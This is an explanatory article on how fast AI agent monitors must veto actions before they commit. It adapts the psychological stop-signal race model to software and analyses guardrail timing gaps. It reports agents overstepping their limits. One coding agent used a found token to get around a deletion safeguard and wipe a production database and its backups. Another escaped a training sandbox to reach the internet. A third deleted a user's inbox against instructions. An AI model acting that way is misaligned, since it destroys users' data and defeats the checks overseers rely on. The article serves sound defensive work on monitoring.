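# Timing constraints on monitors that must stop an AI agent before its actions take effect

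## What does it take to stop an agent's action in time?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or move money, and may work for hours without anyone watching the individual steps. Agents misread instructions and occasionally do things nobody authorised, so companies that run them often use monitors too. A monitor is a program, a second AI model or a person that examines the agent's actions and can raise an alarm or stop them. A veto is a monitor's decision that an action must not go through.

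Even a correct veto prevents harm only if it arrives while the action can still be cancelled, and careful judgment takes time. This problem is older than AI. Psychologists study it in people who have to stop a movement they have already begun, and engineers study it in computers that must respond before a deadline.

Suppose an agent handles a company's correspondence through Gmail and is about to send a customer list to the wrong address. Gmail's "Undo" button can stop the message only before it goes out. According to the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail*, the program waits a few seconds before sending. Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, gives the available delays as 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, with 5 as the default.

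If the company has chosen a 10-second delay and the agent presses "Send" at second 0, the message leaves at second 10. Second 10 is the commit point, the moment after which cancelling the action no longer prevents its effect. The cancellation window is the time from when the agent proposes the action to the commit point, which here is 10 seconds.

The time available to stop an action depends on the route it takes. The University of Alaska warns that the undo option may be missing in other mail programs, so the same email sent through one of those may be impossible to stop. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The database was hosted by a company called Railway. Abdelwahab explains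 on Railway's blog that a customer who deleted a volume (a virtual disk) in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent instead used a long-lived access token it had found on disk to call Railway's programming interface directly, where the deletion ran immediately and could not be undone.

### The parts of the veto delay

The veto delay is the total time from the proposal of an action until a veto has halted it. Noticing is the time before the proposal reaches the monitor at all. Queueing is the wait while the monitor finishes other cases, and deciding is the examination itself. Delivering is the veto's trip back to whatever program is carrying out the action, and halting is the time that program needs to actually stop. The veto is in time if

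*noticing + queueing + deciding + delivering + halting < cancellation window.*

Here is the email again, with invented numbers for a quiet hour and a busy one:

| Part | Quiet hour | Busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Queueing | 1 s | 5 s |
| Deciding | 6 s | 6 s |
| Delivering and halting | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Veto delay | 7.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Against a 10-second window | in time | 1.5 s too late |

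The monitor reaches the same correct verdict on the same email in both columns, but the longer queue makes it too late to stop the customer list from being sent. Everything except the queue adds up to 6.5 seconds, so this monitor can tolerate any queue shorter than 3.5 seconds. With Gmail's default of 5 seconds, it would be late even with no queue. A slower monitor can exceed even Gmail's longest setting, since one reasoning model in *The Agent Knew* (2026) took 33 seconds per call. In practice, all of these times vary, and the window can too, so stopping an action depends on whether the monitor's total time, which is random, is shorter than a window that can also be random.

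Deciding to stop an agent can take up only a small part of the delay before it stops. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet from a sandbox, a closed environment for running it safely. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful external query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. About 147 of the roughly 162 minutes from first query to halt came after a person had seen the alert, so halving the detection time would have saved only about six minutes.

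Delivery of a stop command can fail even when the person with the veto is watching the agent live. In February 2026 Summer Yue told OpenClaw, an agent program running on her Mac mini, to confirm before acting, and then watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", as she wrote in a post reproduced on Willison's weblog (Willison, 2026). Noticing the problem and deciding to intervene can't have taken her long, but she lacked a connection that turned her message into a halt.

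Automated services have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews the reasoning and actions of agents that developers build on OpenAI's models. When the service blocks an agent, the developer can retrieve an alert with a field confirming that OpenAI registered the block. OpenAI cautions that this does not confirm that execution stopped, and asks developers to check their own task and tool records. The developer's application must also stop dispatching actions for that conversation. For some kinds of request, the service can send an alert but cannot stop the agent automatically, because it can block later steps only where it can recognise them as continuations of the same conversation.

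### Making the action wait, or racing it

One way to give a monitor enough time is to make each action wait for its verdict. Such a monitor is called blocking, or synchronous. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how this works. When the agent issues a tool call, the monitor suspends execution before the call can change anything. It then projects the state the system would be in after the call and checks that state against a policy. If the policy forbids the state, the monitor discards it and returns feedback so the agent can try something else. Otherwise, the call runs.

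A blocking monitor holds each action until it reaches a verdict, so even a monitor that needs ten minutes can stop an action in time. But it delays every action, including the great majority that are harmless. If the email monitor from the quiet hour held each of an agent's actions for 7.5 seconds, a task of 200 actions would take 25 minutes longer. Blocking also works only on actions that pass through the monitor. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database got past Railway's 48-hour safeguard by using a route the safeguard didn't cover.

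An asynchronous monitor lets an agent's action proceed without waiting for a verdict. If it runs in parallel with the action, it must veto the action before the commit point. If it runs afterward, on a record of what the agent has already done, it is too late for a veto, and the remedy is to reverse the action, if possible. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring is asynchronous, and OpenAI says that an action may have completed before the service identifies a concern and that stopping the agent does not undo it. The service can still prevent the agent's next action, which helps a lot when harm takes many steps but very little when it takes one. OpenAI recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions alongside the monitoring.

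Some systems combine the approaches, letting an agent prepare an action freely while holding back the final step that makes it irreversible.

### A race in a widely available toolkit

A default setting can determine whether an agent waits for a check to finish or runs alongside it, and developers may not notice. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes checks called guardrails. An input guardrail examines the user's request, often with a small, cheap model. If it finds something wrong, it raises an error that should end the run.

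By default, this check runs in parallel with the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails* guide warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check trips.

*Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025), a code change proposed by a developer in March 2025, would have made the agent wait for its input guardrails to finish before taking its first step. The developer gave the example of an agent with access to a file system and a guardrail against deleting files. Since both start together, the agent might delete a file before the guardrail finishes its check. An OpenAI maintainer closed the proposal three days later, saying that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers could run their own check before starting the agent. When rach asked for the reason, the maintainer said that starting both together reduces latency,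 because the agent has already made progress by the time the check passes.

Running the check alongside the agent's first turn saves time. If the check takes 6 seconds and the turn takes 8, they take 14 seconds in sequence but only 8 in parallel. Nearly all requests are harmless, so nearly every user saves 6 seconds. But if the agent needs only 3 seconds to produce its first tool call, the tool starts 3 seconds before the verdict. The cancellation window in this design is roughly the time the model takes to reach its first tool call with an effect, so a faster model makes the same guardrail less safe.

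Later in 2025 another user, adeelmc, reported a worse problem in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*. In rach's example the verdict comes too late, but in adeelmc's runs tools executed even after the check had tripped correctly and raised its error. The evidence is one user's execution traces, though later fixes listed by OpenAI are consistent with the report. Version 0.8.0 of its Python toolkit cancels the model's task when a parallel input guardrail trips, and version 0.4.13 of its JavaScript toolkit makes certain runs wait for parallel input guardrails before a turn counts as finished.

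OpenAI also added a blocking mode, which developers enable by turning off parallel execution, the default. In this mode, the check finishes before the model is called, so a tripped check prevents any tool calls. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and parallel checks when low latency matters more.

Even in blocking mode, an input guardrail checks the user's request, not what the agent later does about it, and it runs only for the first agent in a chain. The PocketOS deletion began with a routine task, so a check on the request might well have found no problem. To check the agent's actions, the SDK has tool guardrails, which wrap a particular tool and can reject each call before it executes. But OpenAI notes that the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and applying patches to files do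 not pass through these guardrails. This gap matters because an agent can do a great deal of damage with one shell command.

For shell commands and other actions with side effects, OpenAI points developers to human approval. The run records an interruption instead of making the tool call, and the application can store the whole state and resume it once a person has decided, however long that takes. OpenAI's general advice is to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect. The timing is sound because the check examines the exact action just before the commit point, when the action can still be stopped.

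### Wrong verdicts and late ones

A monitor's verdict must be correct as well as timely. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a monitor lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a monitor will stop two harmless actions on average in a task where the agent takes 200 of them.

A parallel monitor can fail to stop a harmful action by misjudging it or by vetoing it too late. Suppose a monitor's verdicts miss 10% of harmful actions, and 20% of its correct vetoes arrive after the commit point. Then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%, of harmful actions take effect. Now suppose the monitor takes longer to reach a verdict, so that it misses only 5% of harmful actions but 40% of its correct vetoes arrive too late. Then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40, or 43%, of harmful actions take effect, so the slower monitor prevents less harm even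 though its verdicts are more accurate.

Some actions have a grace period, a time after the commit point when someone can still reverse the effect before it does harm. Railway added one after the PocketOS incident. Data deleted through its programming interface now stays recoverable for 48 hours, so an "overeager agent" cannot destroy it with a single request, according to Railway (2026). PocketOS had no such promise. The OECD entry records significant data loss, though Abdelwahab reports that Railway eventually recovered the database.

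The damage rate is the harm added per unit of time after the grace period ends. A single action can have a different grace period for each kind of harm it does. If deleted data can be recovered for 48 hours, there is time to prevent permanent loss, but a business that can't run without its database starts losing money as soon as the database disappears. PocketOS was down for 30 hours, and the harm grew throughout. With the misdirected customer list, most of the harm occurs when the wrong person reads it, so finding out a minute later is not much better than finding out the next day.

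## How does the race model predict whether a stop will succeed?

When the veto delay and the cancellation window both vary, a formula can give the chance that a veto comes too late. Psychologists developed it for people who must suddenly hold back a movement, but it assumes so little about how stopping works that one can try it on a program.

### The stop-signal task

Margaret Vince published the first experiment of this kind in 1948, according to *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues, 2014). Researchers now call this kind of experiment the stop-signal task, and *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues) describes a version that 45 researchers recommend.

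In the go task, a person sees an arrow pointing left or right on a screen and presses the matching key as fast as possible. On a random quarter of the trials, "XX" replaces the arrow after a short delay, as a signal not to press. The time from the arrow's appearance to the XX is the stop-signal delay. Most people manage to hold back if the XX appears almost at once, but if it appears late, they have already started to press the key.

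The computer adjusts this delay after each stop trial. If the person stops successfully, the next signal comes later, often by 50 milliseconds (ms), and if they fail, it comes earlier. The delay settles where the person fails on about half of the stop trials. Someone who is good at stopping gets later signals but still fails about as often as anyone else. A session of 200 trials, 50 of them with a stop signal, takes seven to ten minutes.

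People can defeat the purpose of the task by waiting briefly to see whether an XX appears, which makes stopping easy but responding slow. A blocking monitor involves the same tradeoff. Verbruggen and colleagues want to measure how fast people stop, so they recommend keeping stop signals rare, varying the delay and telling participants not to wait.

The computer records when someone presses the key, but when someone successfully stops, there is no key press and no record of when the decision to stop took effect.

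### A race between going and stopping

In 1984, Logan and Cowan modeled each trial as a race between two processes that run side by side. The go process starts when the arrow appears and ends in a key press, and the stop process starts when the stop signal appears. The person withholds the key press if the stop process finishes first, but responds despite the signal if the go process does.

The end of the go process corresponds to an agent's commit point. In people, the final part of a movement may be impossible to stop once it has begun, but Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018) describe this part as very brief in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* and leave it out of their version of the model.

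Suppose that stopping always takes the same time. Psychologists call this time the stop-signal reaction time, or SSRT, and count it from the stop signal to the end of the stop process. If the signal comes at delay *d*, the stop process finishes at *d* + SSRT. Any response that would have finished sooner escapes, and any later one gets stopped. So

*P(respond | signal at d) = F_go(d + SSRT)*

where F_go(x) is the share of go times that are shorter than x.

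In this example, which uses invented but realistic numbers, a person's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and the SSRT is 200 ms. If the signal comes at 250 ms, the stop process finishes at 450 ms. That is half a standard deviation below the mean, so the person responds before then, and fails to stop, on 31% of trials. The table gives the result for other delays, and its last column shows how long the escaped responses took on average.

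| Stop signal at | Stop process finishes at | Failed stops | Mean time of failed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 300 ms | 2% | 263 ms |
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 16% | 347 ms |
| 250 ms | 450 ms | 31% | 386 ms |
| 300 ms | 500 ms | 50% | 420 ms |
| 350 ms | 550 ms | 69% | 449 ms |
| 400 ms | 600 ms | 84% | 471 ms |

How much a delay raises the failure rate depends on the signal's timing. Moving the signal from 250 to 300 ms raises the rate by 19 percentage points, because many go responses finish around that time. The increase is only about 4 points when the signal moves from 100 to 150 ms, because few responses are that fast.

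Real stopping times vary, of course, and the full model allows for this:

*P(respond | signal at d) = ∫ f_go(t) × (1 − F_stop(t − d)) dt*

The term f_go(t) is the density of go times, which describes how often the go process finishes around time *t*. The stop process starts *d* later than the go process, so by time *t* it has been running for *t* − *d*. F_stop(t − d) is the chance that it has already finished, and 1 − F_stop(t − d) is the chance that it is still running and the response escapes. The integral multiplies this second chance by f_go(t) and adds up the results over all times *t* from zero upward. If the stop time is constant, the term in brackets is 1 until *d* + SSRT and 0 afterwards, so the integral reduces to F_go(d + SSRT).

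The formula doesn't assume any particular shape for the two distributions. Matzke and colleagues describe an earlier race model, published by Ollman in 1973, that required go times to be normally distributed and stop times to be exponentially distributed, but the data did not support it. Logan and Cowan dropped such requirements. As a result, according to Matzke and colleagues, Logan and Cowan's model can describe a difference in stopping between two people but can't explain where it comes from.

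The model needs two kinds of independence. On any given trial, a fast go process must not make a fast stop process more or less likely. The stop signal must also leave the distribution of go times unchanged. This second condition lets researchers use ordinary trials, where they see every response, to estimate what the go times would have been on stop trials. People's responses sometimes violate these conditions, especially when the signal comes very early.

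### Estimating a time that nobody can observe

The formula predicts how often stops will fail, given the SSRT. Researchers estimate the SSRT by using the formula in reverse, starting from the share of failures they observed. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend the integration method for this estimate.

Suppose a person completed 200 go trials and failed to stop on 45% of the stop trials. The researcher sorts the 200 go times from fastest to slowest and takes the 90th, because 90 is 45% of 200. Since 45% of responses were not stopped, the stop process must have finished at about the time when 45% of go responses had finished. Subtracting the average stop-signal delay from the 90th go time gives the SSRT.

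In the invented example, a signal at 250 ms produced 31% failures, so the researcher would take the 62nd fastest of 200 go times, which is about 450 ms. Subtracting 250 ms gives about 200 ms, the correct value.

The mean method is a quicker way to estimate the SSRT. When the computer has adjusted the delay until the person fails half the time, going and stopping are equally likely to win the race, and the SSRT should equal the mean go time minus the mean delay. In the example, that is 500 − 300, or 200 ms again. But real go times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which pulls the mean upward, and the person may not fail on exactly half the trials. In simulations by Verbruggen and colleagues, the mean method was more biased and generally less reliable than the integration method.

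Even the better method needs decent data. Participants sometimes don't respond on a go trial, and leaving those trials out would make the go process look faster than it is. The guide recommends counting each one as the longest possible response time. It also advises against estimating SSRT for anyone who failed to stop on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials.

Researchers can partly check these estimates by recording muscle activity. On some successful stop trials, electrodes on the skin detect the finger muscle starting to contract and then relaxing before the key goes down. *Has stopping stopped making sense?* (Weber, Kemp and Hinder, 2026) reports that in healthy young adults this activity typically begins to fall about 160 ms after the stop signal. This time can be measured on a single trial, whereas the SSRT is inferred from many. Unlike the SSRT, it excludes the mechanical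 lag between the muscle and the key, and it is unavailable for trials on which the person stopped before the muscle became active.

### Why failed stops should be fast

The race model makes a prediction that may sound backwards. When people fail to stop, their responses should be faster than their ordinary responses.

Responses that escape the stop signal are faster on average because the stop process catches the slower ones, not because the signal speeds them up. In the example, with a signal at 250 ms, only responses faster than 450 ms can escape. These are the fast part of the ordinary distribution, so their mean is 386 ms instead of 500 ms.

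The model also predicts that a later signal lets more slow responses through, so the average response time on failed stops should rise towards the ordinary average, as it does in the last column of the table. The fastest responses should take the same time at every delay, since they win the race anyway. Logan and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where the distributions started from about the same minimum and spread apart among the slower responses.

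If a participant's responses on failed stops are slower on average than their ordinary responses, either the race model doesn't describe that participant properly or there is too little data to tell. Verbruggen and colleagues say that researchers should not calculate a stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) in that case.

### Slower responses are easier to stop

If a harder task makes go responses 100 ms slower but does not affect the stopping process, the model predicts that the curve of failures against signal delay will shift 100 ms to the right. People will be able to stop at later signals even though they stop no faster. If researchers plot failures against the time available for stopping (the mean go time minus the signal delay), the curves for the easy and hard tasks should coincide.

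Logan, Cowan and Davis tested the model on an easy and a harder task in their 1984 paper, *On the Ability to Inhibit Simple and Choice Reaction Time Responses*. In four experiments, people responded to letters on a screen but tried to withhold the response when they heard an occasional tone. They made the same response to every letter in the simple task, while the response depended on the letter in the choice task. The researchers also varied how they chose the delay between letter and tone, to see whether they could make stopping equally likely in both tasks. The race model's corrections made the results of the two tasks agree, for the group and for individuals, whichever way the delays were chosen.

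Matzke and colleagues describe a further correction that subtracts both the signal delay and the SSRT from the mean go time, then divides by the standard deviation of the go times. The result is the number of standard deviations between the finish of the stop process and the mean go time. In the invented example with a signal at 250 ms, it is (500 − 250 − 200) / 100, or half a standard deviation. Logan and colleagues show why the spread matters with three people's curves. After a correction for mean go time alone, two curves lined up well and the third less so, because that person's go times varied more.

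The early work also suggested that stopping takes longer when the go task involves a choice. Weber and colleagues say they know of no recent publication that compares go tasks with and without a choice in the same people, so the evidence for this finding is old.

### What choice and capacity add

In the 1984 model, "going" is a single process. But a person looking at an arrow has two possible responses and can press the wrong key. Logan and colleagues extended the model in 2014 by letting each possible response run as a separate competitor, alongside the stop process. With two keys, the chance of a left press despite a signal is

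*P(left) = ∫ f_left(t) × (1 − F_right(t)) × (1 − F_stop(t − d)) dt*

"Left" wins if it finishes at time *t* while "right" and the stop process are both still running. Each additional response option adds another term of the same kind. With a single go response, the formula reduces to the 1984 one.

They call this the general race model. It does not specify what happens inside each competitor, so they also built a version in which each competitor gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A competitor can then be slow because it gathers evidence slowly or because its threshold is high.

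One question is whether going and stopping share capacity, so that work on one slows the other. Many mental tasks interfere with each other in this way. If stopping drew on the same capacity as choosing a response, people should take longer to stop when the choice is harder.

Six people each completed 12 sessions and 8,640 trials. They pressed keys to identify five-letter words, choosing from two, four or six possible words depending on the block. On 25% of trials, a tone signaled them to stop. The researchers set five signal delays separately for each person and each number of words, so that the signals covered most of the range of that person's go times.

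Going from two words to four slowed the average response by 132 ms, and going from four to six slowed it by another 101 ms. The same increases raised the average SSRT by only 7 and 5 ms.

Go responses slowed when there were more competitors. If each competitor had run as fast as before, adding more would have made the earliest finish come sooner, so the competitors must have gathered evidence more slowly or required more of it. In the version that fitted the pooled data best, both changed, but mainly the evidence came in more slowly. The rate of stopping stayed the same however many words there were.

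The study had only six participants, and their results differed. One person's SSRT rose by 77 ms between two and six words, and another's rose by 20 ms, while the other four people's SSRTs changed little or fell. When the researchers fitted the data from each person separately, a stop process that did not share capacity gave the best fit for everyone except the person whose SSRT rose by 20 ms. The model also predicted much slower wrong key presses than people actually made. Logan and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of data, since people made errors on fewer than 2% of trials.

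They suggest that stopping may escape interference because the mind gives it priority, although they haven't tested this. If the invented person's go responses become 132 ms slower and their stopping 7 ms slower, with the signal still at 250 ms and the spread unchanged, failures drop from 31% to 4%. A slower agent likewise gives its monitor more time, provided that whatever slows the agent doesn't also slow the monitor.

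### When the stopping time varies

The examples so far assume that stopping always takes 200 ms. Suppose instead that the stopping time varies, following a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 75 ms. Stopping still fails half the time when the signal comes at 300 ms. But it now fails on 5% of trials instead of 2% when the signal comes early, at 100 ms, and on 88% instead of 93% when it comes very late, at 450 ms.

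Variation in the speed of the stop process flattens the curve relating signal delay to the chance of stopping. When the signal comes early, the stop process nearly always wins, so an unusually quick stop gains almost nothing, while an unusually slow one can lose a race it would normally win. When the signal comes very late, the stop process nearly always loses, so an unusually slow stop makes little difference, but an unusually quick one can win.

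It also distorts the estimates. If the integration method were applied to this person, assuming a constant stopping time, it would give an SSRT of 240 ms from the signals at 100 ms and 170 ms from those at 450 ms, although the true average is 200 ms at both delays. Matzke and colleagues explain that such a fall in SSRT at longer delays needn't mean that the race model is wrong. Researchers who use several fixed delays usually average the estimates.

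But an average can hide how groups differ. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis that estimated the whole distribution of stopping times in children with ADHD. The main part of the distribution was no slower than in other children, but the tail of slow stops was longer, which suggests lapses of attention. An average SSRT would have made these children look generally slower at stopping.

### A software monitor in the same race

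None of these psychologists applied the formula to software monitors. The calculation below is a new application, and all its numbers are invented except one measured delay.

The cancellation window takes the place of the go time, and the veto delay takes the place of the signal delay plus the stopping time. Both clocks start when the agent proposes the action. The chance that a correct veto comes too late is then

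*P(late) = ∫ f_window(t) × (1 − F_veto(t)) dt*

where f_window is the density of window lengths and F_veto(t) is the chance that the veto has halted the action by time *t*. As in the human case, this assumes that the two times are independent.

Suppose the windows follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds. This describes an action that is equally likely to commit in any given second, however long it has already been pending. Most windows are then shorter than the mean, with half of them under 7 seconds, and a few are very long. If the veto always takes *D* seconds, the formula becomes

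*P(late) = 1 − e^(−D/10)*

A veto delay of 2 seconds is too long 18% of the time, even though the average window is 10 seconds, because many windows close almost immediately. *The Agent Knew* measured an average of 33 seconds for one call to a reasoning monitor. A delay of that length is too long 96% of the time, even without counting queueing or delivery.

Saving a second helps the fast monitor far more than the slow one. Cutting the fast monitor's delay from 2 seconds to 1 lowers the share of late vetoes from 18% to just under 10%, while cutting the slow one's from 33 seconds to 32 lowers it by less than half a percentage point. Keeping the share to at most 1% requires a delay of about a tenth of a second. The average window isn't enough to predict the share of late vetoes, because if every window lasted exactly 10 seconds, any delay below 10 seconds would prevent them all.

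Failed vetoes, like failed stops, occur on the fastest actions. With the 2-second monitor, the actions that escape have windows of just under 1 second on average. An operator who investigated only the escapes would therefore greatly underestimate how much time the monitor usually has.

Now compare two monitors whose average delay is the same. One always takes 2 seconds. The other takes 1 second in 90% of cases and 11 seconds in the remaining 10%, perhaps because it looks harder at difficult cases. That also averages 2 seconds. For the second monitor,

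*P(late) = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.1)) + 0.1 × (1 − e^(−1.1)) = 0.15*

Under the exponential window, the uneven monitor is therefore late 15% of the time, compared with 18% for the steady one. Its slow vetoes usually arrive too late, but they are only a tenth of the total. The rest arrive a second sooner than the steady monitor's, which more than offsets the delay in the slow ones.

If the window always lasts exactly 3 seconds instead of varying randomly, the steady monitor is never late, while the uneven one is late in the 10% of cases where it takes 11 seconds. Being faster in the other 90% doesn't help, because 2 seconds was already fast enough.

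Which monitor is better therefore depends on how the lengths of the windows are distributed. Gmail's undo period is fixed by a setting, so the operator of a monitor there needs to know how often its veto takes longer than that period. When a check must finish before a model's first tool call, the window changes from run to run. The operator then needs to measure both the check's time and the model's time to its first tool call across many runs before using the formula to predict how often the check will finish too late.

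## Where does the race model fail, and does it describe software?

The formula for late vetoes comes from experiments on people, and people don't always behave as it predicts. Most of the exceptions have a counterpart in software.

### When the stop process never starts

In the race model, every stop signal starts a stop process, so an early signal should almost always succeed. But people sometimes miss the signal or don't act on it, and then the go process runs unopposed. Psychologists call this a trigger failure. It can happen at any delay, so it puts a floor under the failure rate. If *p* is the chance of a trigger failure and stopping otherwise takes a constant time,

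*P(respond | signal at d) = p + (1 − p) × F_go(d + SSRT)*

The person in the earlier example has go times that average 500 ms and an SSRT of 200 ms. With a stop signal at 100 ms, this person should fail to stop 2% of the time. A 10% chance of trigger failure raises that to 12%. The integration method would then give an SSRT of 283 ms, making someone who stops quickly but unreliably look slow.

Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, separated the two problems by treating failed stops as a mixture. Some are fast responses that finish before the stop process does, and the others are trigger failures, which take as long as ordinary responses. In data from two earlier experiments on healthy people, they estimated that trigger failures occurred on 7% and 10% of stop trials. The floor is hard to see in raw data. In the second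 experiment, which included many early signals, it was visible for only about a third of the participants.

Both experiments also included people with schizophrenia, who had seemed slower at stopping. Matzke, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Failures of cognitive control or attention?*, estimated that these patients had trigger failures on 17% and 18% of stop trials. Even allowing for these failures, the patients were slower to stop, by 25 ms in one experiment and 40 ms in the other, apparently because stopping began later. The groups were small (17 and 10 patients), and only the second experiment gave strong evidence of a difference. Failure rates also vary between individuals. *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway* reports trigger failures in every participant, at rates from 2.5% to 45%.

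In software, a trigger failure means the monitor never gets called. It may have crashed, or the action may have taken a route that the monitor doesn't cover, like the shell commands that skip tool guardrails in OpenAI's toolkit. Suppose 5% of harmful actions take such a route, and a 2-second monitor is too late for 18% of the rest. Then about 22% of harmful actions (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.18) take effect even if every verdict is correct. An instantaneous monitor would still miss the 5% that bypass it.

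Matzke and colleagues assume that trigger failures are equally likely at every signal delay, which is reasonable for lapses of attention. Software failures, however, are often systematic. A monitor might catch every email and miss every shell command, and an average failure rate of 5% would hide that, so the operator needs a separate rate for each tool.

### When a stop signal slows the response instead

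If the stop signal leaves the go process unchanged, as the race model assumes, failed stops should be fastest when the signal comes early.

Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, checked this with 860,568 trials from 675 people. They compared failed stops with the ordinary responses immediately before them, so that gradual changes in a person's speed wouldn't affect the result. When the signal came less than 200 ms after the go stimulus, failed stops were on average slower than ordinary responses. Trigger failures can't explain this, because they should produce responses of ordinary speed. The early signal seems to have slowed the response without preventing it.

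The effect is hard to measure because people rarely fail to stop after such an early signal. It was clear in only 6 of the 25 experimental conditions individually, but it was clear when the researchers pooled them. It matters for the estimates because about half of all stop signals in these data came within 200 ms. Excluding these signals shortened the estimated SSRT in 24 of the 25 conditions.

*Proactively Adjusting Stopping* found no violation in four checks of its own data, including the one from Bissett and colleagues. It suggests that its go task may have been too easy to produce one, since people only had to press the arrow key that matched an arrow on the screen. *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* gives that idea some support. When people compared numbers, failed stops were 62 ms faster than ordinary responses for the easiest comparisons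 but only 21 ms faster for the hardest, and the smaller difference could have been due to chance.

Bissett and colleagues consider two kinds of explanation. The problem may be limited to early signals, perhaps because a lapse of attention sometimes delays both going and stopping. Or the strength of stopping may vary at every delay, and a weak stop may only slow the response. A weak stop that starts early has longer to act, so its effect is easier to see. If stopping does vary this way, excluding the early signals would not fix the estimates, because the later signals would have the same problem.

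### When deciding whether to stop takes effort

In most stop-signal experiments, every signal means stop. A monitor's task is harder because it must first decide whether the action is harmful. In *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, Verbruggen and Logan (2015) gave 192 people a task closer to the monitor's. Participants classified a digit or letter, and on a quarter of trials a second symbol appeared beside it. If the second symbol matched a cue they had seen earlier, they had to drop the first response and press a different key; otherwise, they had to ignore the symbol.

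For half the participants, the matching symbol never changed, and the responses they failed to stop were 43 ms faster than ordinary responses, as the race model predicts. For the other half, the symbol changed every trial or every four trials, and the responses they failed to stop were 7 ms slower than ordinary ones. Symbols that participants should have ignored also slowed their responses, by 93 ms in the first group and 130 ms in the second. Verbruggen and Logan conclude that deciding whether to stop draws on the same mental capacity as choosing a response. This is compatible with Logan's six-person experiment, in which harder go tasks barely slowed stopping, because a tone always meant stop in that experiment and participants had little to decide.

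An agent and its monitor can also compete for capacity if they run on the same overloaded servers. If the load doubles both the agent's time to the commit point and the monitor's time to a veto, vetoes arrive in time exactly as often as before. But if a fixed timer sets the window, as in Gmail, the load delays the veto without extending the window, so more vetoes can arrive late.

How often a veto arrives late also depends on whether slow vetoes coincide with short windows. Suppose the window is 4 seconds for half of an agent's actions and 8 seconds for the other half, while the veto takes 3 seconds half the time and 6 seconds the other half. The veto is late only when it takes 6 seconds and the window is 4 seconds.

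- If the two times are independent, this happens for 25% of actions.
- If heavy load lengthens both together, every 6-second veto meets an 8-second window, and no veto is late.
- If a burst of quick actions makes a queue at the monitor, every 6-second veto meets a 4-second window, and 50% are late.

The average window and the average veto delay are the same in all three cases, so an operator who recorded only those averages could not tell the cases apart. The race formula assumes the first case. To check that assumption, the operator has to record the window and the veto delay for the same action.

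### Why an independent race works at all

The brain cells that start an eye movement and those that keep the gaze fixed inhibit each other, so it is puzzling that a model of two independent processes predicts behaviour so well. To explain this, Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007), in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain*, proposed a simple network of one go unit and one stop unit. Each unit builds up noisy activity over time, and the eyes move if the go unit reaches a threshold. The stop unit can lower the go unit's activity.

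According to the review *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements*, this network reproduced both the behaviour and the recorded activity of the cells only if the stop unit acted late and strongly. For most of the stopping time, the go unit stays active as if there had been no stop signal. The two units interact only briefly at the end, so an independent race is a good approximation.

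A monitor that kills a program works in much the same way. It may examine an action for six seconds without affecting it, and then the operating system ends the program almost at once. But many programs check for a cancel request only between steps. If a step lasts 10 seconds and the request arrives at a random moment during it, the program runs for another 5 seconds on average. The earlier email example allowed 0.3 seconds for delivery and halting combined, which would be far too little here. These programs wait until a step ends because stopping partway through can leave a file half written. An operator who wants both a quick halt and intact files has to make the steps short.

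### The search for a point of no return

Psychologists have long asked whether a movement passes a point after which a person can no longer stop it. De Jong and colleagues looked for this point in 1990 by recording what the body was doing before a visible response. Some successful stops included brief muscle activity, which shows that a movement can be stopped after it has started.

*Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports a later limit, in the force that people apply to a sensor. On some trials the force began to change after a stop signal but stayed above a threshold, and the person did not move. Once the force fell below that threshold, the person moved.

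In a 2016 experiment, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues studied movements that people start when they like. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment as a game against a computer. About two seconds after a green light came on, participants could press a floor button with one foot whenever they wanted. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light told them to stop. At first the red light came at random. Then the researchers trained the computer to recognise the readiness potential, a change in brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement, and to turn on the red light when it detected one.

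People could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun if the red light came more than about 200 ms before the foot moved. *Probing for Intentions* compares this with Matsuhashi and Hallett's earlier estimate of 130 ms, which they obtained with a different method.

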